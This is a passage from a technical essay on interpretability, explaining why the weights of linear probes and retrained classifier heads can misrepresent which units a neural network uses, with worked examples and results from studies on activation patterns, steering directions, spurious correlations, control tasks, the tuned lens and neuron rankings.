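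A pattern is still an incomplete measure of information. Multiplying a unit's activation by ten multiplies its entry in the pattern by ten, and a noisy unit can have a large entry even though its activation is a poor guide to the class. Dividing the difference in means by the unit's standard deviation within a class helps with both problems. But a unit can carry information even when the difference is zero. If a unit's activation is 1 on half the fish, −1 on the other half, and 0 on everything else, its mean is 0 both for fish and for everything else, yet the activation identifies fish perfectly.

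### Informative units with no weight

The reverse error is to assume that a unit with a small weight carries little information. Suppose units 1 and 2 both have a variance of 1 within each class and a covariance of 0.5. On fish photographs, the mean of unit 1 is 2 higher than on other photographs, and the mean of unit 2 is 1 higher. The weights of the best linear classifier are then proportional to

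(2 − 0.5 × 1, 1 − 0.5 × 2) = (1.5, 0)

Unit 2 gets a weight of zero, although a threshold on its activation would classify about 69 per cent of examples correctly if the classes were equally common. Unit 2 behaves like a copy of unit 1 at half strength with extra noise, so it adds nothing once the head has unit 1. The pattern is proportional to (2, 1), which shows that unit 2 is informative. The excess contribution did well in the previous example but misses unit 2 here, because it multiplies the difference in means by a weight of zero.

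The sign of a weight can also mislead. If the mean of unit 2 is only 0.5 higher on fish, the weights are proportional to (1.75, −0.5). Unit 2 is more active on fish than on other things, but its weight for fish is negative.

### How often do weights mislead?

Haufe and colleagues also tested their formula on simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 measurements each and correlated the fitted weights with the true pattern of the signal. The average correlation was 0.44 for logistic regression without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Converting the weights to activation patterns raised the average to between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three. The classifiers consistently gave large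 weights to the upper-right corner, which contained no signal.

Given the L1 result, a sparse head's short list of weights doesn't imply that only a few units carry the signal. Some units on the list may be there because they cancel noise.

This simulation was a difficult case, because the distractor made up 60 per cent of the data and the signal only 10 per cent. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) investigated how much the problem depends on such choices. They took recordings from electrodes inside the skull of one epilepsy patient at rest and kept 38 good channels. They divided the recordings into two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to some channels in one of them, so the noise was real but they knew where the signal was. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the noise level and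 the number of channels with a signal from 2 to 38.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda fitted a linear support vector machine and a linear classifier that selects whole channels. Both ranked some channels without a signal too highly, but only when the signal was weak. Channels without a signal seldom reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and present in many channels. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong. They conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted to show where the signal is.

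This usefully corrects the idea that weights are always misleading, but it's hard to apply to a new problem because, as the researchers say, it is not straightforward to tell which combination of signal strength and spread is present. The experiment also used noise from a single patient. And when most of the 38 channels contain a signal, few are left that could be false positives.

### Does a noise-cancelling unit matter?

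In the Gaussian example, the head clearly relies on unit 2, since setting that unit to zero raises the head's error rate from 1.0 to 6.9 per cent. The large weight on unit 2 is therefore not an error, and Haufe and colleagues agree that such weights are not a sign of a badly fitted classifier. Unit 2 carries no information about the class by itself, but it does once we know the activation of unit 1, because it helps us estimate how much of that activation is noise.

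Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) made this distinction precise in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. An encoding model predicts each brain feature from the experimental condition, and a feature is relevant to the model if it varies with the condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from all the features together, and a feature is relevant if removing it makes the best possible prediction worse. A comparison of class averages is a simple encoding model, and a retrained head is a decoding model.

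What a researcher can conclude also depends on whether the condition comes before or after the brain activity. If the condition is a stimulus that the experimenter chooses at random, the rules are as follows:

| Varies with the stimulus | Needed for the best prediction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The stimulus affects the feature |
| Yes | No | The stimulus affects the feature only through other measured features |
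| No | Yes | The feature provides context |
| No | No | The feature does neither |

Unit 2 in the Gaussian example provides context. Other researchers called such features confounds, but Weichwald and colleagues reject the term because it suggests that these features make the results uninterpretable. The informative unit with no weight belongs in the second row of the table. Decoding relevance alone doesn't show whether the stimulus affects a feature, so a head's weights can't either.

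They illustrated the rules with scalp recordings from 17 people who were told either to rest or to plan an arm movement. They reduced the recordings to six components. All six varied with the instruction, but only two, from areas involved in movement and vision, were relevant to decoding. Someone who looked only at the decoding model would have missed the other four. They concluded that the instruction affected the other four only indirectly, but this is less certain, because it treats a failure to detect relevance as evidence that there was none.

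If we choose photographs by class and record a network's activations, the class is the stimulus. A difference in a unit's mean activation between classes then shows that the choice of class affects the unit, but not which part of the photographs is responsible. For example, the unit may respond to fingers that appear in the fish photographs rather than to the fish.

The rules support weaker conclusions when the condition is a response that follows the activity, such as a movement or a network's answer. A feature that varies with the response may cause it, or the two may share a common cause. A feature that doesn't vary with the response can't be a cause of it, provided we assume faithfulness, which means that no influences are hidden by cancelling exactly. Weichwald and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely unless there is a particular reason for it in nature.

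Training a classifier provides such a reason. In the Gaussian example, fitting chose weights that make the covariance between unit 2 and the head's score exactly zero, even though changing unit 2 changes the score. If the original network cancels noise in the same way, a unit can influence the network's answer without being correlated with it, and only intervening on the unit would reveal the effect.

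### Concept directions in image models

In image models, the same issue arises with concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defined these vectors using the weights of a linear classifier. For "striped", for example, the classifier is fitted to separate photographs of striped objects from random photographs.

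In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) proposed using the activation pattern instead. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. To compare the two methods on concepts whose true directions were known, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped the parts of computer-generated birds. The true direction was the change in activations when an image gained the concept.

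As the theory predicts, in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, while the weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The comparison with the true direction somewhat favours the mean difference, because the true direction is also a difference between activations.

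Pahde and colleagues' other tests are more independent. In the bird data, each of ten classes had a single defining part, such as the wings or beak, so an accurate network had to use that part. They measured how often a small step along a concept's direction would raise the logit of its class, which should happen for about half the images if the concept had no influence. Using the mean difference as the direction gave a result as far from one half as possible in three networks, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. Using the classifiers' weights gave the same result in ResNet18 but a result closer to one half in the other two, which understated how much those networks depended on the part.

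Pahde and colleagues also tried to stop networks from using unwanted cues, by fine-tuning them with a penalty on sensitivity to the cue's direction. They then estimated how much of each prediction came from the part of the image that contained the cue. The results for VGG16 were:

| Direction | Timestamp | Band-aid |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Classifier weights (four methods) | 0.54–0.60 | 0.43–0.50 |
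| Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The advantage was much smaller in the other networks. For the timestamp in ResNet18, the share fell only from 0.30 to 0.28 with the mean difference and to 0.29 with the classifiers. When every test image had a timestamp, the mean difference raised ResNet18's accuracy from 54 to 73 per cent, while it reached at most 60 per cent with the classifiers. However, the mean difference also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84 to 76 per cent. When every X-ray had been brightened, ResNet18's accuracy was 74 per cent with logistic regression and 67 per cent with the mean difference. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights when the aim is to detect whether a concept is present.

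### Detecting and steering in language models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a similar contrast in the LLaMA-2 language models. They recorded activations on simple true and false statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and looked for a direction that represents truth. They point out that logistic regression can miss this direction even if it exists. If the statements also vary along another direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction, the classifier tilts its weights to reduce the interference.

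Their alternative, mass-mean probing, uses the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they multiply this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives the weights of linear discriminant analysis. This reverses the step that Haufe and colleagues use to get from weights to patterns. Mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, but their directions changed the models' outputs more when Marks and Tegmark used them to try to make the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

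The Gaussian example suggests a reason. Suppose we move an example from the negative class's mean, (−1.5, 0), until its score x₁ + 2x₂ equals that of the positive class's mean. Moving along the pattern takes it to (1.5, 0), which is that mean. Moving along the weights takes it to (−0.9, 1.2). The head gives both points the same score, but moving along the weights hardly changes unit 1 and puts unit 2 about three standard deviations from its usual value. Later layers that depend on unit 1 may respond very little to this change, or respond strangely because the activations are unlike those of either class.

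In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of direction on a much larger scale, using 500 concepts and two layers in each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. They tested every direction as a detector on labelled texts and as a steering vector while the model responded to instructions.

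Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any one of them lowers it sharply. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half the instructions and reported the score on the other half. The averages over the four layers were:

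| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods showed no statistically significant difference in how well they detected concepts, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well as the classifier and was better in all four layers. A head's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its weights point in a direction that affects the model. The mean difference still steered poorly compared with the prompt, so these results show only that it comes closer than the classifier's weights to the direction the model uses.

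The classifier had no advantage in detection, even though cancelling noise should help. This may be because the test texts included difficult negatives that were absent from training, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense. Weights that cancel the noise in one set of texts may not cancel it in another.

A direction can also steer a model well but be poor at detecting what its activations contain. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a shift in Gemma-2-2B's activations for each of the 500 AxBench concepts. The shifts had an average steering score of 0.867, but their average AUC as detectors was only 0.571, not much better than guessing. The steering score is not directly comparable with those in the table because the training procedure was different.

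## Does the new head describe the network it was fitted to?

A retrained head depends on the frozen features, the labels it has to predict and the examples used to fit it. Only the features come from the network. Two researchers can therefore freeze the same network at the same layer, fit their heads correctly and still get different maps of which units matter for each class.

### True labels or the network's own answers

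Researchers usually fit a new head to the true labels, which favours weights that give the right answer even on photographs the original network gets wrong. If the aim is to describe the network, it is better to fit the head to reproduce the original network's output probabilities for each photograph. For example, if the network classifies a photograph of a bat as a bird, the new head should too.

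Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a head and a network agree. Suppose each is right on 90 of 100 photographs in a two-class task. They agree on all 100 if they make the same ten mistakes, on about 82 if their mistakes are independent, and on only 80 if they have no mistakes in common. The photographs that the network gets wrong are therefore an especially useful test of agreement.

Counting matching answers ignores confidence. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 and the head gives it 0.6, both answer "bird", but they are far from equivalent. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference. With p_c as the network's probability for class c and q_c as the head's, it is

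Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the example it is about 0.23. The KL divergence differs from the cross-entropy against the network's probabilities only by an amount that doesn't depend on the head, so the fitting problem is still convex.

At the last hidden layer, the original head already gives a weight for each unit and class, so no fitting is needed to describe the network. A new head fitted to the network's own probabilities would recover those weights, because they bring the divergence to zero. The recovered weights could still differ by a shift common to all classes, or along directions in which the activations never vary. A head fitted to true labels at the same layer can be very different from the original.

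### Same features, different weights

The best evidence comes from research on spurious correlations, patterns that predict the class in the training data but have no real connection with it. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses a data set called Waterbirds, made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images.

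They trained a ResNet-50 on these photographs, froze it, and replaced its head with a new one. They fitted the new head with an L1 penalty to about 500 other photographs in which every combination of bird and background was equally common, so the background no longer predicted the bird. They repeated the fitting for a total of ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

They used the same method on three other data sets. In CelebA, the classes are blond and not blond, and only 1 per cent of the training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the head classifies how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue for contradiction. In CivilComments, mentions of identity groups are a misleading cue for toxicity. The table gives the average accuracy and the worst-group accuracy in per cent. The worst group is the combination of class and cue with the lowest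 accuracy.

| Data set | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Both heads used the same frozen features, so the original errors did not come from a lack of information about the birds. In another test that supports this, a network trained only on photographs with matching backgrounds was right on 38.4 per cent of the worst group in ordinary test photographs, but on 94 per cent when the birds appeared on plain grey. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a whole photograph was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. They conclude that the errors came from the head's weights, not the features.

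A small calculation shows how the same features can lead to such different weights. Let the class be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with equal numbers of each. The activation of a bird unit is the class plus noise with a variance of 1. A background unit has an activation of exactly 1 on water and −1 on land. If ρ is the correlation between background and class, the weights that minimise the squared error are

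(1 − ρ²)/(2 − ρ²) for the bird unit and ρ/(2 − ρ²) for the background unit

| Backgrounds that match | ρ | Bird unit | Background unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The background unit has almost five times the weight of the bird unit in the first fit and zero weight in the second, although neither unit has changed. The second head classifies birds better, but it describes a network trained on the first kind of data less accurately. Someone who read the second head's largest weights might conclude that the network recognises waterbirds by their feet and beaks, when the network's predictions depend heavily on the water in the background.

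The features still limit what a new head can do. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the original ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 per cent by refitting the head on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4 per cent.

Earlier work had suggested that refitting the head helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the fitting data more directly. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for training the network and for fitting the new head, while keeping the amount of data constant. The new head clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when its data were better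 balanced than the network's, and reduced it when they were less balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at the head's ratio. A refitted head can therefore reproduce the biases of its own fitting data rather than those of the network below it.

Preprocessing the activations differently can also change the head. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) compared raw, standardised and whitened activations in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Whitening rescales activations, as standardising does, and also removes the correlations between them. With the same examples and labels, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over raw activations and 23.6 over standardised ones.

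This happens because the L2 penalty favours directions along which the activations vary widely, just as it favours units with a large scale. In Waterbirds, these directions seem to include the background. Whitening removes this preference by giving every direction the same variance. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the misleading cue may not lie along high-variance directions. Standardising makes weights easier to compare, but on Waterbirds the head did about ten points worse with standardised activations than with unmodified ones.

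### Units that carry two signals

Refitting can remove a misleading cue completely only if some units, or combinations of units, represent only that cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined this unit by unit in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. They repeated the procedure on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions, where nearly half of the benign training cases had a coloured patch on the skin and none of the malignant ones did. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.86 to 92.55 per cent for birds and from 64.38 to 85.84 per cent for lesions, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.29 to 77.72 per cent.

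The new heads gave zero weight to 65 per cent of the units for birds and 96 per cent for lesions. An L1 penalty drops informative units that nearly duplicate others, as well as irrelevant ones, so Le and colleagues go too far in concluding that refitting identified the irrelevant units.

Le and colleagues' maps of where single units were active are more informative. Some units that the new head dropped responded mainly to patches or image edges, and some that it kept responded only to lesions. Other units responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. The new head kept some of these units, so patches could still affect its predictions. The evidence is a few example images, and the researchers warn that activation maps may be inaccurate.

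Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the mixing on artificial images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. The photograph determined the class, but the digit usually matched it. They replaced one half of an image at a time with the same half of another image and measured how much the output changed. If E_photo and E_digit are the two changes, the photograph's share of the effect is

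E_photo / (E_photo + E_digit)

averaged over images. It was 69.9 per cent for the original network and 81.6 with a refitted head, compared with 95.6 for a network trained on images where the digit did not predict the class.

Most of the remaining dependence came from averaging each channel over the image. At a single position, a channel usually responded to either the digit or the photograph, but the average combined both in one number, so the head could not weight them separately. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with one that learned which positions to count, the photograph's share rose to 95.2 per cent. In an importance map, a unit may therefore keep a large weight because of one signal while also carrying another.

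Adding units from earlier layers gives a head more features to use. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) used Head2Toe's method to select features from the whole network, then fitted a head to balanced data. Compared with a head on the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.99 to 88.59 per cent on CelebA but fell from 92.76 to 90.85 on Waterbirds. On a skin-lesion dataset it rose from 67.31 to 69.69, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

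Most of the selected features came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues used unbalanced data for the selection, more came from early layers, perhaps because the misleading cues are strong there. The fitting data can therefore affect which layers and units seem important.

### What bypassing the later layers loses

An earlier layer has no original head to read, and some of its units matter only because of the later layers that the new head replaces. The standard example is the exclusive-or function, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

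For example, the original network could classify photographs of a table with two lamps, where the class is 1 if exactly one lamp is lit. Unit a is 1 when the left lamp is lit, and unit b is 1 when the right lamp is lit. The next layer has a unit r = max(0, a + b − 1), which is active only when both lamps are lit, and the network's output is a + b − 2r.

| a | b | Class | r | a + b − 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
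| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network is always right. Now suppose we freeze it at a and b and fit a yes-or-no head to equal numbers of all four cases. With both weights and the constant at zero, the predicted probability p is ½ in every case. The gradient for a's weight is the average of (p − y)a, where y is the class, and only the two cases with a = 1 contribute:

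¼[(½ − 1) + (½ − 0)] = 0

The gradients for b's weight and the constant are also zero. The loss is convex, so no other weights can give a lower loss. The best head therefore gives both units zero weight and assigns each class a probability of one half for every photograph, even though the two units together determine the class exactly.

Other scores miss the units too. Each lamp is lit equally often in both classes, so the activation pattern and the excess contribution are zero. Yet setting a to zero in the original network changes its answer to b, which is wrong whenever the left lamp is lit, so accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Fitting the new head to the network's own answers doesn't help, because here they match the true labels.

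The fitting data also matter here. If the collection has no photographs with both lamps lit, the class equals a + b, and the head gives both units positive weights. But when one lamp is already lit, lighting the other changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, the opposite of what the weights imply.

A head with its own hidden layer could build a unit like r and classify all four cases correctly. But it would no longer have one weight per unit and class, and it might compute something the original network never does.

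### Untrained networks and random labels

Even a linear head can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned, so an untrained network is a useful control. In Alain and Bengio's handwritten-digit experiment, untrained layers cut the error from 8 to 2 per cent, with the biggest improvement at the first ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The lamps show how random features can help. A random layer might happen to contain the unit max(0, a − b), which is active only when the left lamp alone is lit. A linear head could then compute the class exactly as

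b − a + 2 max(0, a − b)

No training produced this unit, and its large weight would not show that the network had learned anything about lamps.

Training on an unrelated task can have a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only to tell the digit 0 from 1, then fitted a new head to its features using images with a digit in the top half and a coat or dress in the bottom half. The new head distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1 per cent accuracy, although the original task did not require the network to represent the difference. For cars and trucks, the accuracy was only 61.4 per cent.

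A second control changes the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted heads that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A head can only predict these tags by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define "selectivity" as the head's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

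A linear head was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, and the difference, its selectivity, was 26.0. A head with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible head was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of them as "craftspeople", whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

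They also used both controls together. Their untrained network had random layers for combining words but kept ELMo's trained representations of single words. The results for a linear head were:

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The second layer has almost the same accuracy as the untrained one, but its selectivity is higher. This suggests that the head fitted to the second layer relied less on recognising individual words and more on what training had added.

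Random labels are not a perfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the heads were fitted to a random model, so control accuracy depends on the features as well as on the head's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. It argues that this makes the control a task of pure memorisation, unlike natural language.

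The control also has to preserve any shortcut the head could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), heads predicted success or failure from a language model's activations at different positions in a text. A head could do well by recognising the position and predicting its usual success rate, so the study shuffled the labels only among examples at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 real heads had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

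One can test an importance map by repeating the fit many times with shuffled labels and comparing each real weight with the range of weights that arise by chance. The range matters as well as the average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used random labels and random directions as controls and found that the two controls differed more in spread than in mean.

A head can pass these controls and still describe the network poorly. In Jiang's experiments on whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, heads fitted to shuffled labels stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent accurate, while heads fitted to the real labels were almost perfect. This rules out memorisation as the explanation for their accuracy, but the network itself may not use the information.

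### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is a linear readout that its designers fitted to a model's own predictions and then compared with the model's responses to interventions. It improves on the logit lens, an older method that applies a language model's original head directly to the activations of an earlier layer. The head can be applied there because a transformer's running total has the same length at every layer, but the results can be misleading. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in some models the logit lens often just predicted the input word.

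They also measured the lens's bias, which is the KL divergence between the model's average prediction over many texts and the lens's. The bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

One reason is that different layers can represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens therefore learns a translation for each layer before it applies the original head:

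TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

h is the list of activations, A is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Belrose and colleagues fitted A and b to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final predictions. They chose this target over true labels, which would encourage the lens to learn more than the model had. The tuned lens was more accurate than the logit lens and had much less bias.

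To test whether the lens and the model depended on the same features, they found the directions that most influenced the lens. They removed each direction by setting the activations along it to their average value, then measured how much this changed the lens's output and, separately, the running model's final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and no direction had a strong effect on the lens but little effect on the model. By contrast, Tiwari and colleagues found features that had large weights in a truth probe but little influence on the model's answers.

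This is good evidence that the lens describes something the model uses. However, the correlation may partly reflect variance, since removing a direction along which activations vary widely would disturb almost any output. The evidence also concerns directions, which can combine many units, so it doesn't validate a ranking of single units.

The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Even the directions that barely affected the lens had some effect on the model's output. We would expect this if later blocks combine features in ways that a linear readout can't. The lamp example is such a case, and a tuned lens would also give both units zero weight there.

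Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the two outputs changed in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the activations along the lens's ten most influential directions with values from another text, then compared how each output changed. The changes were more similar at later layers, where the lens bypasses fewer blocks.

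## Does the network use the units that the new head weights most?

A unit can encode a quantity perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network small enough to check this by hand. It takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called i, j and k, and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units:

| Unit | Activation | Weight in the output |
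|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + j | 0 |
| 2 | i + j + k | 1 |
| 3 | k | 0 |

The network's answer comes entirely from unit 2, because units 1 and 3 both have an output weight of zero. A probe can still read i + j from unit 1 and k from unit 3 without error, so someone who saw only the probe results might conclude that the network adds i and j first and then adds k.

Geiger and colleagues test for this with an interchange intervention, which replaces a unit's activation with the one it has on a different input. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the three units have activations of 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. On the inputs 4, 5 and 6, unit 1 has an activation of 9. If the network got its answer by adding units 1 and 3, replacing unit 1's activation of 3 with this 9 would change the first output to 12, but it stays at 6.

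A retrained head can put weight on the wrong units here even if we fit it to the network's own output. Because unit 2 always equals the sum of units 1 and 3, a head with weights (a, b, c) reproduces that output for every input if a + b = 1 and b + c = 1. The original weights (0, 1, 0) satisfy both conditions, but so do many others. A very weak L2 penalty picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is (1/3, 2/3, 1/3). The new head then uses units 1 and 3, which the original head doesn't. An L1 penalty would recover the original weights, but only because this network gets its answer from a single unit.

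Even a score that measures a unit's effect doesn't show which inputs the unit uses. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network adds four numbers. One unit holds the sum of the first two and another holds the sum of the last two. On the inputs 3, 4, 5 and 2, both units have an activation of 7, and a standard attribution method gives both a score of 7. Both scores are correct, although the units add different inputs.

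Geiger and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so the examples prove only that a network can hold information it doesn't use. Finding out how often this happens in trained networks requires experiments.

### Three rankings of the same neurons

Dalvi and colleagues tested their probe-weight rankings only in the probe. When they zeroed neurons inside the original models, they chose the neurons using a different ranking, based on importance to the model as a whole.

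Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested rankings of neurons by probe weight in the language model itself. They searched two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, for neurons that encode grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output. They covered nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers, which gave 156 settings for each model because not every language has every attribute.

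They ranked the neurons in three ways. For the weight ranking, they fitted a linear probe and took each neuron's mean absolute weight over the possible values of the attribute. For the Gaussian ranking, they fitted a probe that models activations with bell-shaped distributions, and added neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the probe's performance. For the mean-difference ranking, which needs no probe, they compared each neuron's mean activations for each pair of values, such as singular and plural, and added up the sizes of the differences.

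Researchers usually judge such a ranking by giving its top neurons to the probe that produced it and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. Accuracy can be high because the probe is good, even if the neurons are badly chosen, or because the neurons are well chosen, even if the probe is mediocre. They therefore tried every ranking with both probes, and added a random ranking and a reversed version of each of the three.

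In almost half the settings, all three rankings beat the random one, and the random one beat all the reversed ones. In the other settings, the choice of probe could affect accuracy more than the choice of neurons. The Gaussian probe was sometimes more accurate with random or even worst-first neurons than the linear probe was with its own best-first list. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe was more accurate even with random or worst-first neurons. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity, which means that part of its success came from memorising words.

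With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate when it used the Gaussian ranking than when it used its own. Its own ranking became better only as the number of neurons grew. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than the other two, so a researcher looking only at probe accuracy would have had little reason to choose it.

### Changing the tense of a verb

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the selected neurons in the running model and looked at which words it predicted in English, Spanish and French. In most settings, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When they zeroed many more, the model mostly predicted punctuation.

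A more precise intervention shifts each selected neuron towards its usual activation for another grammatical value. If q_k(z) is neuron k's mean activation on words with value z, the new activation is

h_k + α_k [q_k(new) − q_k(old)]

where α_k falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. For tense, the intervention succeeds if "makes" becomes "made". It doesn't count as a success if the word becomes "prepared", because the verb has changed as well.

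In layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences for Spanish gender changed only the gender in 37 per cent of predictions. The total error rate was 49 per cent, so the shift caused some other mistakes too. Zeroing the same neurons changed only the gender in 0 per cent of predictions, and the total error rate was 1 per cent. Someone who tried only zeroing would have concluded that these neurons hardly matter.

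The table gives the success rates in M-BERT, in per cent, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The three figures in each cell are for layers 2, 7 and 12.

| Attribute | Probe weights | Gaussian probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39, 37, 51 | 26, 34, 41 | 38, 34, 46 |
| Spanish number | 28, 26, 23 | 19, 20, 16 | 35, 25, 40 |
| Spanish gender | 29, 29, 26 | 25, 31, 16 | 37, 33, 35 |

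In M-BERT, ranking neurons by mean difference beat ranking them by probe weights in 19 of the 24 combinations of attribute and layer, and it usually needed fewer neurons. The results were closer in XLM-R, where the mean difference won 11 times and the weights eight, with five ties. In three models trained on one language each, the mean difference won 13 times and the weights eight, with three ties. The Gaussian ranking generally did worst, although its short lists of neurons had been the best for probing.

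English tense is the clearest exception. Ranking by weight did better than both other rankings in all three layers of M-BERT, XLM-R and the English-only model. In layer 7 of XLM-R, the success rate was 34 per cent with the weights and 9 per cent with the mean difference. A probe's largest weights can therefore pick out neurons that the model uses, sometimes better than the alternatives do.

The test also favours the mean difference. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to its difference in means, so ranking by that difference selects the neurons that will move furthest. A neuron with equal means for both tenses would not move at all, however much the model depended on it. The larger movements may also be why the mean-difference lists caused more unrelated errors. This bias makes the success of the weights on English tense more impressive and the mean difference's 19 wins in M-BERT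 less impressive.

### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction can matter to a model even if most of the features with the largest weights in the probe do not. Tiwari and colleagues found a case of this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where they divided a probe into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations and usually involves many neurons, so the results apply to maps of single neurons only by analogy.

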